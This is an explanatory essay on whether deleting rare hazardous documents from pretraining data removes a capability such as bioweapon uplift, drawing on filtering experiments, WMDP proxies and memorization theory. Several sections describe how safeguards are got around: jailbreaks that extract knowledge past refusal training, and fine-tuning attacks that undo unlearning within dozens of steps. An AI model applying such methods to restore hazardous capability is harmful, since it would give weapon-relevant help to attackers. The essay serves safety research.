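# Whether removing rare hazardous examples from training data removes the capability

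## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Pretraining data filtering means deleting selected material from the text an AI model learns from, before training starts. In 2025 researchers began to test it as a safeguard against dangerous skills, above all the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose a few thousand documents in a collection of many millions teach such a skill. If a developer deletes them and trains a model on the rest, will the model lack the skill?

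Removing rare hazardous examples from training data may not remove the capability. The filter may miss some of the documents, or the model may work out what they contained from harmless biology that stayed in. Someone may teach the deleted material to the finished model or paste it into a question. The deletion may also remove useful knowledge. These possibilities matter more now than a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

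### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers assemble a corpus, a very large body of writing, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each point in the corpus. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. One such adjustment, computed over a batch of text, is a step. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of modest size, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. A date or a laboratory method ends up in the parameters because it helps to predict the text that mentions it, not because anyone enters it by hand.

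Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a test text and report the result in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Loss is useful here because researchers can measure it even on models too small to answer exam questions. A model with high loss on medical articles but ordinary loss on philosophy papers has probably learned little medicine.

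There are two main ways to give a model new knowledge after pretraining. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the model's parameters, so the effect lasts. The second is to put a document in the model's input along with the question, as a chatbot with a search tool does when it fetches a web page. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model can use the document only while it remains in the input.

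### What a filter takes out

The forget domain is the subject that the filter is meant to remove, and the retain domain is everything the model should still do well. The parts of the retain domain closest to the forget domain are the hardest to preserve. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, for example, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine and keep biology. No developer has a perfect list of which documents belong to which domain, so a classifier, usually a small model or a list of keywords, decides. It sometimes misses documents in the forget domain and sometimes removes documents in the retain domain.

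Precision and recall measure a filter's two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 belong to the forget domain, and a filter deletes 2,000 documents, 900 of them from the forget domain. Its recall is 90 percent, because it caught 900 of the 1,000 hazardous documents. Its precision is 45 percent, because only 900 of its 2,000 deletions were correct. A hundred hazardous documents remain in the corpus, and 1,100 harmless ones are gone. Precision is low even though the filter wrongly deleted only about 1 percent of the harmless documents, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1. Real filters can perform similarly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology with 44 percent precision at 98 percent recall. A developer can set a classifier to flag documents on weaker evidence,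 which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

### Two meanings of "rare"

Discussions of filtering call hazardous material rare, and the word covers two quite different situations.

One kind of rare example is the only one of its type in the training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle. The sizes of these groups typically have a long tail, meaning that many groups are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A group that contributes exactly one example to the training data is called a singleton. A model has memorized that example if it gets it right only because the example was in its training data. A learner that sees one example of something can't tell whether similar examples will appear later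 or whether this one is an outlier.

The other situation is a small domain. Shilov and colleagues used a corpus of English Wikipedia articles and chose biology as their forget domain. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the corpus's 3.7 billion tokens, or roughly 137 million tokens. They think this share is probably larger than that of dangerous material in real corpora. But even a domain that makes up a tenth of a percent of a corpus this size contains millions of tokens, and its main facts will appear many times in different words.

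If a developer deletes the only document that states a fact, the model can learn that fact only by inferring it. If the developer instead deletes 99 percent of a domain of 137 million tokens, the model can still learn from the remaining 1.4 million or so. The two cases overlap, because even a small domain can repeat its basic facts throughout and describe an obscure procedure in perhaps one document. We therefore can't use a theorem about singletons to settle what happens when a developer filters a whole subject, or learn much about any single fact from an experiment that filters the whole subject.

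### Three tests of "removed"

To say that a capability is gone can mean at least three things, and O'Brien and colleagues designed a test for each.

The simplest requirement is that the model score near chance on questions about the forget domain, which is 25 percent with four answer options. On the biology questions of WMDP, a benchmark described below, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on the probability it assigns to each answer separately. A low score can also be misleading, because a model that declines to answer or produces gibberish when a certain topic comes up will do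 badly on questions whose answers are still in its parameters.

The relearning test checks for that kind of hidden knowledge. Researchers fine-tune the model on text from the forget domain and record how much training it takes for the score to return to that of an unfiltered model. They may also fine-tune it on unrelated text, to see whether the capability returns without being retaught. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. No model can therefore pass the test absolutely, and the test instead measures how much computing and data it takes to restore the capability. That amount matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

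In an open-book test, the model's input includes a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it, and tested models under both conditions. It is debatable whether a safeguard should have to pass the open-book version. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can find the document could read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that finding and using the right document is itself a skill. Human experts search better than novices, and a model that has knowledge of a subject may likewise use a search tool better than one that lacks it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

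### Why researchers test proxies

Researchers test filtering on a proxy, a harmless or less harmful subject that stands in for the dangerous one, for two reasons. First, publishing an exam on how to build a weapon would help the people it is supposed to guard against. Second, filtering experiments require training models from scratch, which is expensive, so the models tend to be small, and small models are bad at dangerous tasks whatever their training data. If the unfiltered model already scores at chance, the filtered model's failure doesn't show that filtering removed the capability.

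The most common proxy is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues built it for more than $200,000 and described it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions are more specialised than textbook knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, but stop short of instructions for a weapon. They cover knowledge that leads to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is a component of it. The team left out questions that experts flagged as too sensitive.

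WMDP measures factual knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real assistance may require abilities the benchmark doesn't test, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

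Li and colleagues checked their proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They gave these questions to two models before and after trying to erase the models' hazardous knowledge. Both times, the models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts, but weaker evidence that they track dangerous abilities, since both sets test recall in the same format.

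Other teams have used proxies less closely related to the hazard to get a clear signal. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to display dangerous skills, whereas fairly small models can learn some medicine. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) concerns models trained on protein sequences instead of text, and its proxy is viral proteins in general. Its evaluations measure "capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm."

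Results from any of these proxies apply to a real hazard only if several assumptions hold. The hazardous material must be spread through the corpus in a similar way, and a classifier must be able to recognize it about as well. This is doubtful where a dangerous subject overlaps with a useful one, as attack and defence do in cybersecurity. The deleted knowledge must also be something that an attacker needs and that the model cannot reconstruct from what remains. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, while the aim is to find text that makes a model *better at* medicine, some of which may not look medical. Finally, results from small models must hold for large ones. Proxies can also understate how well filtering works. Medical articles are free to download, but good training data on weapons should be much harder for an attacker to obtain, so a proxy may make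 relearning look easier than it would be for a real hazard.

### Safeguards added after training

Before filtering attracted much attention, developers relied mostly on changing the finished model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves its knowledge in place, so a cleverly worded prompt, called a "jailbreak", can often get the knowledge out. Unlearning tries to alter a finished model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. A standard method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which came out of the WMDP project. When a model processes text, it produces internal states, which are long lists of numbers that encode what the text is about. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces a meaningless state. For such text, the training shrinks the distance between the internal state *h* and α*u*, where *u* is a fixed random direction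 and α is a large constant. A second term in the training objective keeps the states for harmless text where they were. RMU is still a common baseline, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with it on WMDP.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed circuit breaking from RMU in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, but dropped the random target. Circuit breaking trains the model until its internal state on harmful text is at right angles to the state the original model would have produced, so that the rest of the computation can no longer use what the old state encoded. Zou and colleagues designed it to interrupt a harmful answer midway, whatever trick prompted it. This makes it a stronger defence against jailbreaks than refusal training, which supervises only the output text.

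Neither method resists fine-tuning well. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that the most durable safeguards in tests by outside teams lasted several hundred. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an early version of their method does not prevent relearning in models with public parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless material is sometimes enough to bring the old behaviour back.

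A model cannot learn a branch of biology from nothing in a few dozen steps, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that persist underneath. Rathi and Radford conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

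The argument for filtering the training data is that a model that never saw the hazardous text should have no hidden knowledge of the subject to uncover, so an attacker would have to teach it. That takes good data, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect would become the bottleneck more than computing power. They add that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

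## 2017 to 2020: how models can fit every odd example and still predict well

The case for filtering assumes that a model gets its knowledge of a subject from the documents about that subject. To judge that assumption, we need to know what one unusual training example adds to a finished model, and what the model would have learned from the other examples without it. Theorists worked this out for some simple models between 2017 and 2020, while trying to explain why neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, including its errors, still do well on new data.

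The puzzle came from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave a random label to every image in CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned all of these labels. On new images it was right 9.8 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fit them perfectly, but it was right on 86 percent of new images. Adding regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, raised this to 89 percent. A larger network trained on more than a million randomly labeled images in 1,000 classes fit 95 percent of the labels.

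These networks could evidently memorize a whole dataset, yet they still learned general patterns from real labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fit every example, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorizing the exceptions.

### What textbook theory had predicted

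Classical learning theory limits the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Up to constants and minor terms, the limit has the form

error on new data − training error ≤ √(capacity / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and capacity measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. The practical advice was to choose a model large enough to capture the real pattern but too small to capture the accidents. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, quote a textbook according to which models that fit every example are "unlikely to predict future data well at all."

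One standard measure of capacity is how well a family of models can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues' networks fit them almost perfectly, so their capacity was close to the maximum and the formula could not rule out any error rate up to that of guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle and explains that the networks could not have been simple, because a simple model would have failed to fit the random labels.

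Belkin (2021) argues in *Fit without fear* that experiments on kernel machines make one defense of the classical theory implausible. The defense is that the true labels contain few mistakes, so a perfect fit to them is mostly correct. A kernel machine predicts by adding up contributions from all the training examples, with similar examples counting for more. If there are two classes and coin flips replace 80 percent of the labels in both the training and test data, even the best possible predictor will get at least 40 percent of the test labels wrong. Kernel machines that fit every noisy training label came close to this best possible error. To explain this, a capacity formula would have to give an error rate between 40 percent and the 50 percent that guessing achieves, without using the amount of noise. Belkin knows of no general formula that precise.

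### A smooth prediction with spikes in it

Theorists made progress by studying rules simple enough to analyse directly. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It fits every training label, and with enough data its error rate is at most twice the best possible. But if even one training example is mislabelled, every new input closest to it gets the same wrong label.

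In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) described a rule that shrinks the region spoiled by a wrong label. The rule joins neighbouring training examples into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and blends the labels at the corners. If one corner has a wrong label, the blend is wrong only where that corner outweighs all the others combined. In *d* dimensions this is 1/2^*d* of the shape, compared with about 1/*d* under the nearest-neighbour rule. In ten dimensions, that is about 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent.

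A second rule does better still. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, predict the label at a point *x* by averaging the labels *yᵢ* of all training examples within a chosen radius:

prediction at *x* = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (distance from *x* to example *i*)^*a*.

As *x* approaches a training example, that example's weight grows without limit, so the prediction there equals its label exactly. A short distance away, the prediction again depends mostly on the neighbouring examples. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved that, if *a* is less than half the number of dimensions, the average squared error shrinks with more data at the fastest rate any method can achieve on functions of the same smoothness, even though the rule fits all the noise.

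Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe such predictors as a sum of two parts, *f*₀ + Δ. *f*₀ is smooth and useful for prediction. Δ is a set of narrow spikes, one at each training example, that make up the difference between the smooth prediction and the actual label.

Under a rule like this, deleting an example removes its spike. If other examples lie within the radius, the rule then returns their average at that point, which may be close to the deleted label or far from it. If there are none, it returns zero by convention. Deleting an example can therefore remove the original prediction entirely or barely change it, depending on what else is in the data.

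These theorems concern average error on randomly drawn inputs, which a narrow spike barely affects, so a test that measures this average can miss the spike. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra connect this to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail. A targeted search finds them easily, though random sampling seldom does. Similarly, a hazardous document that a filter missed could enable a model to answer the one question the document covers without noticeably changing the model's general test score.

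### When a perfect fit is harmless in linear regression

The averaging rules above don't involve any training, but Bartlett, Long and colleagues studied a method closer to those in practical use, linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each input *x* is a list of numbers. The model multiplies each number by its own weight from a list θ and adds up the results. The labels equal the prediction of some ideal weights θ\* plus random noise. Because there are more weights than examples, infinitely many choices of θ fit every label exactly. The theorem concerns the minimum-norm choice, whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

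Ordinary training also finds this minimum-norm solution. Zhang and colleagues show that in a linear model, each training step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a combination of the training inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only perfect fit of that kind. The model's weight therefore stays at zero in any direction in which no training example has a component.

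How much harm the noise does depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. Set aside the *k* largest. Two "effective ranks" then measure how many directions share the remaining variance:

*r*ₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

*R*ₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If 500 directions remain and all have equal variance, both ranks are 500. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1. Now let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least a certain constant times *n*. Provided *k*\* is well below *n*, the model's error in excess of the ideal weights' error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

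‖θ\*‖² λ₁ · max(√(*r*₀/*n*), *r*₀/*n*) + σ² (*k*\*/*n* + *n*/*R*ₖ\*),

where σ² is the scale of the noise. (This leaves out terms that depend only on how high a probability one demands.) The first part reflects how well *n* examples can pin down the ideal weights. The second is the price of fitting the noise, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved a lower limit of the same form, so no cleverer analysis could make that price disappear. If *k*\* is not well below *n*, the expected excess error never falls below a fixed fraction of the noise.

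Overfitting is harmless when a few directions account for most of the variation and the rest is spread fairly evenly over many more minor directions than there are examples. The model uses the minor directions to fit the odd labels. A new input has only a little of each minor direction, and mostly not the same ones, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction. For example, with 1,000 examples, *k*\* = 10 and *R*ₖ\* = 100,000, the bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000, or 0.02.

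These conditions can be strict. In an infinite-dimensional space where the variances are fixed and the *k*th largest falls roughly as a power of *k*, overfitting is harmless only if the variances fall almost exactly as 1/*k*, just enough faster to keep their sum finite. More patterns of variances work when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

### A deletion in two directions

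Most of the theorem concerns error from noise, but deleting examples mainly affects the other source of error, the part of the ideal weights that lies in directions the training data don't cover. A made-up example with two directions and no noise shows how.

Suppose all the ordinary training examples lie along a direction *u*. The rare example is *h* = 0.8*u* + 0.6*v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length one. Here *u* represents general biology and *v* represents whatever is peculiar to the hazardous document. The true weights on *u* and *v* are both 1, so the correct prediction for *h* is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. A model trained on all the examples, including *h*, learns both weights and predicts 1.4.

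Now delete *h* and train again. The ordinary examples still fix the weight on *u* at 1. Nothing in the data involves *v*, so the minimum-norm model gives it a weight of 0 and predicts 0.8 for *h*. About 57 percent of the correct value survives, although the model has never seen *h*. The share depends on how much the rare case overlaps with the ordinary data:

| Rare case | Prediction with it in the data | Prediction after deletion | Share remaining |
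|---|---|---|---|
| *v* (no overlap) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 0.6*u* + 0.8*v* | 1.4 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.8*u* + 0.6*v* | 1.4 | 0.8 | 57% |
| *u* (full overlap) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Deleting the hazardous examples removes the capability completely if they don't overlap with the ordinary data, and has no effect if they overlap fully, because the ordinary data then already determine the answer. Most real subjects presumably fall somewhere in between.

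The percentages also depend on the true weights, so 57 percent isn't a general estimate. If the true weight on *v* were −1, the correct answer for *h* would be 0.2, but the filtered model would still predict 0.8 because it would apply the ordinary pattern to a case that breaks it. A filter should therefore protect better against knowledge that is surprising given the rest of the corpus than against knowledge a competent reader could have guessed.

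Adding *h* back to the ordinary data restores the fit, because that single example is enough to set the weight on *v* to 1. Fine-tuning the filtered model on *h* alone also restores the prediction for *h*, but it changes the prediction for *u*. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note that gradient descent on a linear model, if it converges, ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point. From weights of (1, 0), that point is (1.48, 0.36), which gives exactly 1.4 for *h* but raises the prediction for *u* from 1 to 1.48. An attacker who wants to keep the model's ordinary abilities would have to mix in some ordinary data. One example is enough here only because one direction is missing. If deletion had removed 50 independent directions, restoring them all would take at least 50 examples.

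By the same arithmetic, missed documents look worrying, because examples other than *h* can also restore *v*. Suppose the filter misses a document that is almost entirely ordinary, 0.99*u* + 0.14*v*. Together with the ordinary data, it determines the weight on *v* as exactly as *h* would. Noise makes this less worrying, because an error of 0.1 in that document's label shifts the weight on *v* by about 0.7. In principle, a model can learn a subject from faint traces of it, but it needs many of them, or very clean ones.

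### How far this carries over to large models

Bartlett, Long and colleagues cautioned that their theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models under some conditions, but even then the inputs violate one of the theorem's assumptions. The linear theory is also still unfinished. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when "smallest" is measured by something other than the sum of squares, whether overfitting is harmless can depend on whether the data follow a bell curve.

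Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mind the spikes* that, when inputs have a fixed number of dimensions, a predictor that overfits noisy data has a lasting excess error unless it is much spikier than the minimum-norm fit. Infinitely wide networks with the common ReLU activation (the simple function that each unit applies to its input) are too smooth to meet this condition, so overfitting harms their predictions. Adding tiny, rapid oscillations to the activation function can fix this. In an ordinary network, an odd example's influence may therefore spread to nearby inputs instead of staying in a narrow spike. Removing the example would then also change the model's answers about neighbouring subjects.

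These theorems may not apply to language models. O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, which is too many for a model to fit its whole corpus exactly. Such a model may still memorize particular passages, but the theorems about perfect fits don't determine which ones.

The largest difference between the two-direction example and a real network is that *u* and *v* are fixed before training starts, whereas a network learns its own features as it trains. The choice of features matters a great deal even for linear models. When Zhang and colleagues fit one to images of handwritten digits, its error was 1.2 percent on raw pixels and 0.6 percent after a standard transformation of the images, though the second solution had a larger norm. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first trained on randomly labelled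 images sometimes learned a later task better and sometimes worse, so even examples with meaningless labels had shaped the features.

Deleting hazardous documents could therefore deprive a model of some features that it would have used elsewhere. The harmless documents that remain could also teach the model features that represent most of the deleted material, which would mean the two sets overlap more than their text shows. Nobody can calculate that overlap in advance for a real subject, so there is good reason to retrain models and measure what they have lost.

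The word "harmless" also understates the value of fitting odd examples that are rare but correct. Bartlett, Long and colleagues treat whatever departs from the linear pattern as noise, so in their analysis fitting it can at best do no damage. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on memorization for grouping rare, correct examples with noise. When an odd example is correct, the spike that fits it is the model's only record of something true, which is why Feldman could prove that accurate learning sometimes requires memorization.

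## 2019 to 2021: why accurate learning can require memorizing rare cases

The theorems about perfect fits show that fitting odd examples can be harmless, but other methods perform as well on the same problems without fitting them. Feldman found that a learner must memorize rare examples to be accurate when rare cases make up much of the data it will later be used on and many of them appear only once in its training data. His analysis applies directly to filtering because he defined memorization by comparing a model trained with an example to a model trained without it.

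### Groups of unknown size

Feldman's model divides all possible inputs into *N* subpopulations, or groups, and every member of a group has the same correct label. The data then arise in four steps:

1. Each group receives a frequency, picked at random from a list of possible frequencies (the prior). Rescaling makes the frequencies add up to one.
2. Each group receives a correct label. The labels may follow a pattern or be as arbitrary as dice rolls.
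3. The learner sees *n* labelled examples, drawn at random according to the frequencies. It may know the prior, but not which group has which frequency.
4. The learner produces a predictor. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same mixture.

The best strategy is to give every group in the data the label observed there and to make the best available guess about the rest. Feldman proved how much worse any other learner must do:

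expected error ≥ best possible error + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of groups seen exactly ℓ times that the learner gets wrong),

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the number of groups is an average over datasets. For singletons, the weight is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group and E denotes an average. To see where this comes from, note that a group of frequency α turns up exactly once with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1). The extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next example also comes from that group. So τ₁ is the probability that a new example belongs to a particular group, given that the group has appeared once so far.

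Failing to fit rare examples can substantially increase a learner's error. Under Zipf's law, a common long-tailed pattern, the *i*th most frequent group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their group, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. Feldman calculates that if a learner doesn't fit them, its error is about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which has an error of about 15 percent when there are ten equally common labels.

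Ignoring singletons, the examples that are the only ones from their group, adds a lot of error only if a good share of the probability lies in groups with frequencies around 1/*n*, which a learner should expect to see about once in *n* examples. If all the rare groups are far rarer than that, the data may still contain many singletons, but ignoring them adds almost no error because their groups will hardly ever come up again.

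Real examples of a group are similar but not identical, so fitting one helps only if the effect carries over to the others. Feldman extended the theorem to this case by multiplying each weight by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely predictions on a training example match predictions on new members of its group. He proved that this number is close to 1 for singletons with certain linear classifiers when the inputs have many dimensions and the groups are nearly unrelated. He expects deep networks to behave similarly.

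### An example with 10,000 groups

Suppose there are 10,000 groups. A hundred common ones share half the probability equally, and the other 9,900 share the other half equally. Each rare group then has a frequency of 1 in 19,800. If a learner sees 10,000 examples, the groups divide roughly as follows:

| Groups | Number | Share of future cases |
|---|---|---|
| Common, seen about 50 times each | 100 | 50.0% |
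| Rare, seen at least twice | 908 | 4.6% |
| Rare, seen exactly once | 3,017 | 15.2% |
| Rare, never seen | 5,974 | 30.2% |

A learner that memorizes everything it sees will be right on about 70 percent of future cases, plus any it guesses correctly from groups it has never seen. If it ignores the groups it saw only once, it can lose up to 15 percentage points of accuracy. Correct guesses reduce that loss, by half if there are two equally likely labels.

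Suppose a filter deletes one of the 3,017 singletons. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.005 percentage points, or half a question on a test of 10,000 questions. Chance alone moves the score on such a test by about 45 questions, so a developer could not detect the deletion from an average score. But accuracy on questions about the deleted group drops from 100 percent to the level of guessing, so the developer has to test the deleted material directly to find out whether the filter worked.

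### Why the learner can't skip the useless examples

All the rare groups in that example are equally common, so every singleton is equally worth memorizing. Feldman also considered a mixture in which most singletons are not worth memorizing. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, half the probability in this mixture belongs to 5,000 groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half belongs to 50 million groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million.

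The learner will see about 1,840 singletons of the first kind and 5,000 of the second. Memorizing the first group prepares it for 18 percent of future cases, while memorizing the second prepares it for 0.005 percent. But both kinds look the same in the data, since each is a single example with no relatives. They differ in how often their relatives will appear later, and the learner has no information about that. To benefit from the useful singletons, it has to memorize all 6,840.

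The same reasoning explains why good learners memorize some wrong labels. If the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any alternative, fitting it still gives the lowest expected error. Not fitting it raises the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by the difference between the probability of the observed label and that of the next most likely label. If a mislabelled example has many similar examples with correct labels, the learner can infer the right label from them and should ignore the wrong one.

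Unlike Feldman's learner, a developer can use a classifier to judge from a document's content whether it is hazardous. The developer could instead limit how much a model memorizes from *any* example by using differential privacy, a training method that bounds each example's effect on the finished model. Feldman cites experiments in which differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers.

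Feldman worked out the effect of such a limit in a case with 5,000 groups, ten labels and a cap that halves the most a model can memorize from any one example. The cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 examples and by about 3.5 points with only 10,000. A general limit would therefore do the most damage in subjects with little data. Most of these subjects are harmless, which is a reason to prefer deleting selected documents.

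### Scoring memorization and influence

Feldman's memorization score for a training example *i* is

mem(*i*) = P(model is right about *i*, trained with *i*) − P(model is right about *i*, trained without *i*).

The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the model's starting parameters. If 95 percent of models trained with the example get it right and 20 percent of those trained without it do, its score is 0.75. The influence score replaces the example being tested. It measures how much training on *i* changes the probability that the model is right about some test example *j*:

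infl(*i*, *j*) = P(model is right about *j*, trained with *i*) − P(model is right about *j*, trained without *i*).

In both formulas, the second term is the accuracy of a filtered model, one trained on all the data except that example. A high memorization score means that deleting the example sharply lowers accuracy on it. If a model gets an example right and the score is low, the model can learn the answer from the rest of the data. If models trained without an example still predict it correctly 70 percent of the time, its score can't exceed 0.30, however thoroughly a model trained with it has stored it.

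The score can mislead when a fact appears more than once. If two documents state it, deleting either one leaves the other, so both score close to zero even though deleting both would remove the fact. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, report that researchers who wanted to pay data owners fairly criticized the score for this. Others defend it as suitable for measuring the memorization of rare examples. For filtering, it makes sense to calculate the difference for the whole set of documents that the developer plans to delete. Researchers continue to propose other measures, including one in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

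### A test on images

Feldman's theory depends on a prior that nobody can observe, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory's consequences in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They used the labelled image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

Calculating the scores directly would have required retraining many times without each image, or millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 percent of the images, so that every run helped to score every image. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets. About 2,800 models trained on any one CIFAR-100 image and about 1,200 did not, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score.

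This shortcut slightly changes what the score means, because other images are missing too. Suppose an image has one exact twin, and a model classifies it correctly only if it was trained on at least one of the two. The original score would be zero. Under the shortcut, the twin is also missing from 30 percent of the models trained without the image, so the score is about 0.30. With four twins, the score falls below 0.01.

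About 32 percent of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or higher. Deleting them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. That difference is modest for a third of the dataset, but the high-scoring images included both unusual pictures from which a model can learn and ambiguous or mislabelled ones. On MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples, memorization mattered much less. On CIFAR-100, networks of different designs tended to memorize the same images, so whether a model memorizes an image seems to depend more on the data than on the network.

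*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found the same pattern in text that Feldman and Zhang had found in images. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, deleting the 30 percent of training examples that models memorized most lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for deleting a random 30 percent. The study measured memorization with influence functions, which use calculus to estimate the effect of deleting an example without retraining the model. Usynin and colleagues consider this method less reliable for deep networks, although it reproduced the pattern here.

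The more direct evidence for the theory comes from pairs of training and test images in the same class. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. If singletons matter for the reason Feldman gave, there should be many such pairs, and most of the test images in them should depend on just one training image.

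| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The two pictures in most pairs looked alike to a human. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflects how people collected the data more than how common rare cases are. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those were separate pictures of similar things.

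Feldman and Zhang then deleted every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a pair, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and trained new models. Accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent on the 888 test images in those pairs, and from 76.06 to 73.52 percent on the whole test set. The paired images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost on the whole set. Deleting about 2 percent of the data removed much of one specific ability and left the rest almost intact, which is what a developer wants from a filter.

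However, 45 percent accuracy is far above the 1 percent expected from guessing among 100 classes, so the other training images were still enough for many correct answers. Feldman and Zhang also chose these pairs because deletion affected them strongly, so a typical deletion should have a smaller effect.

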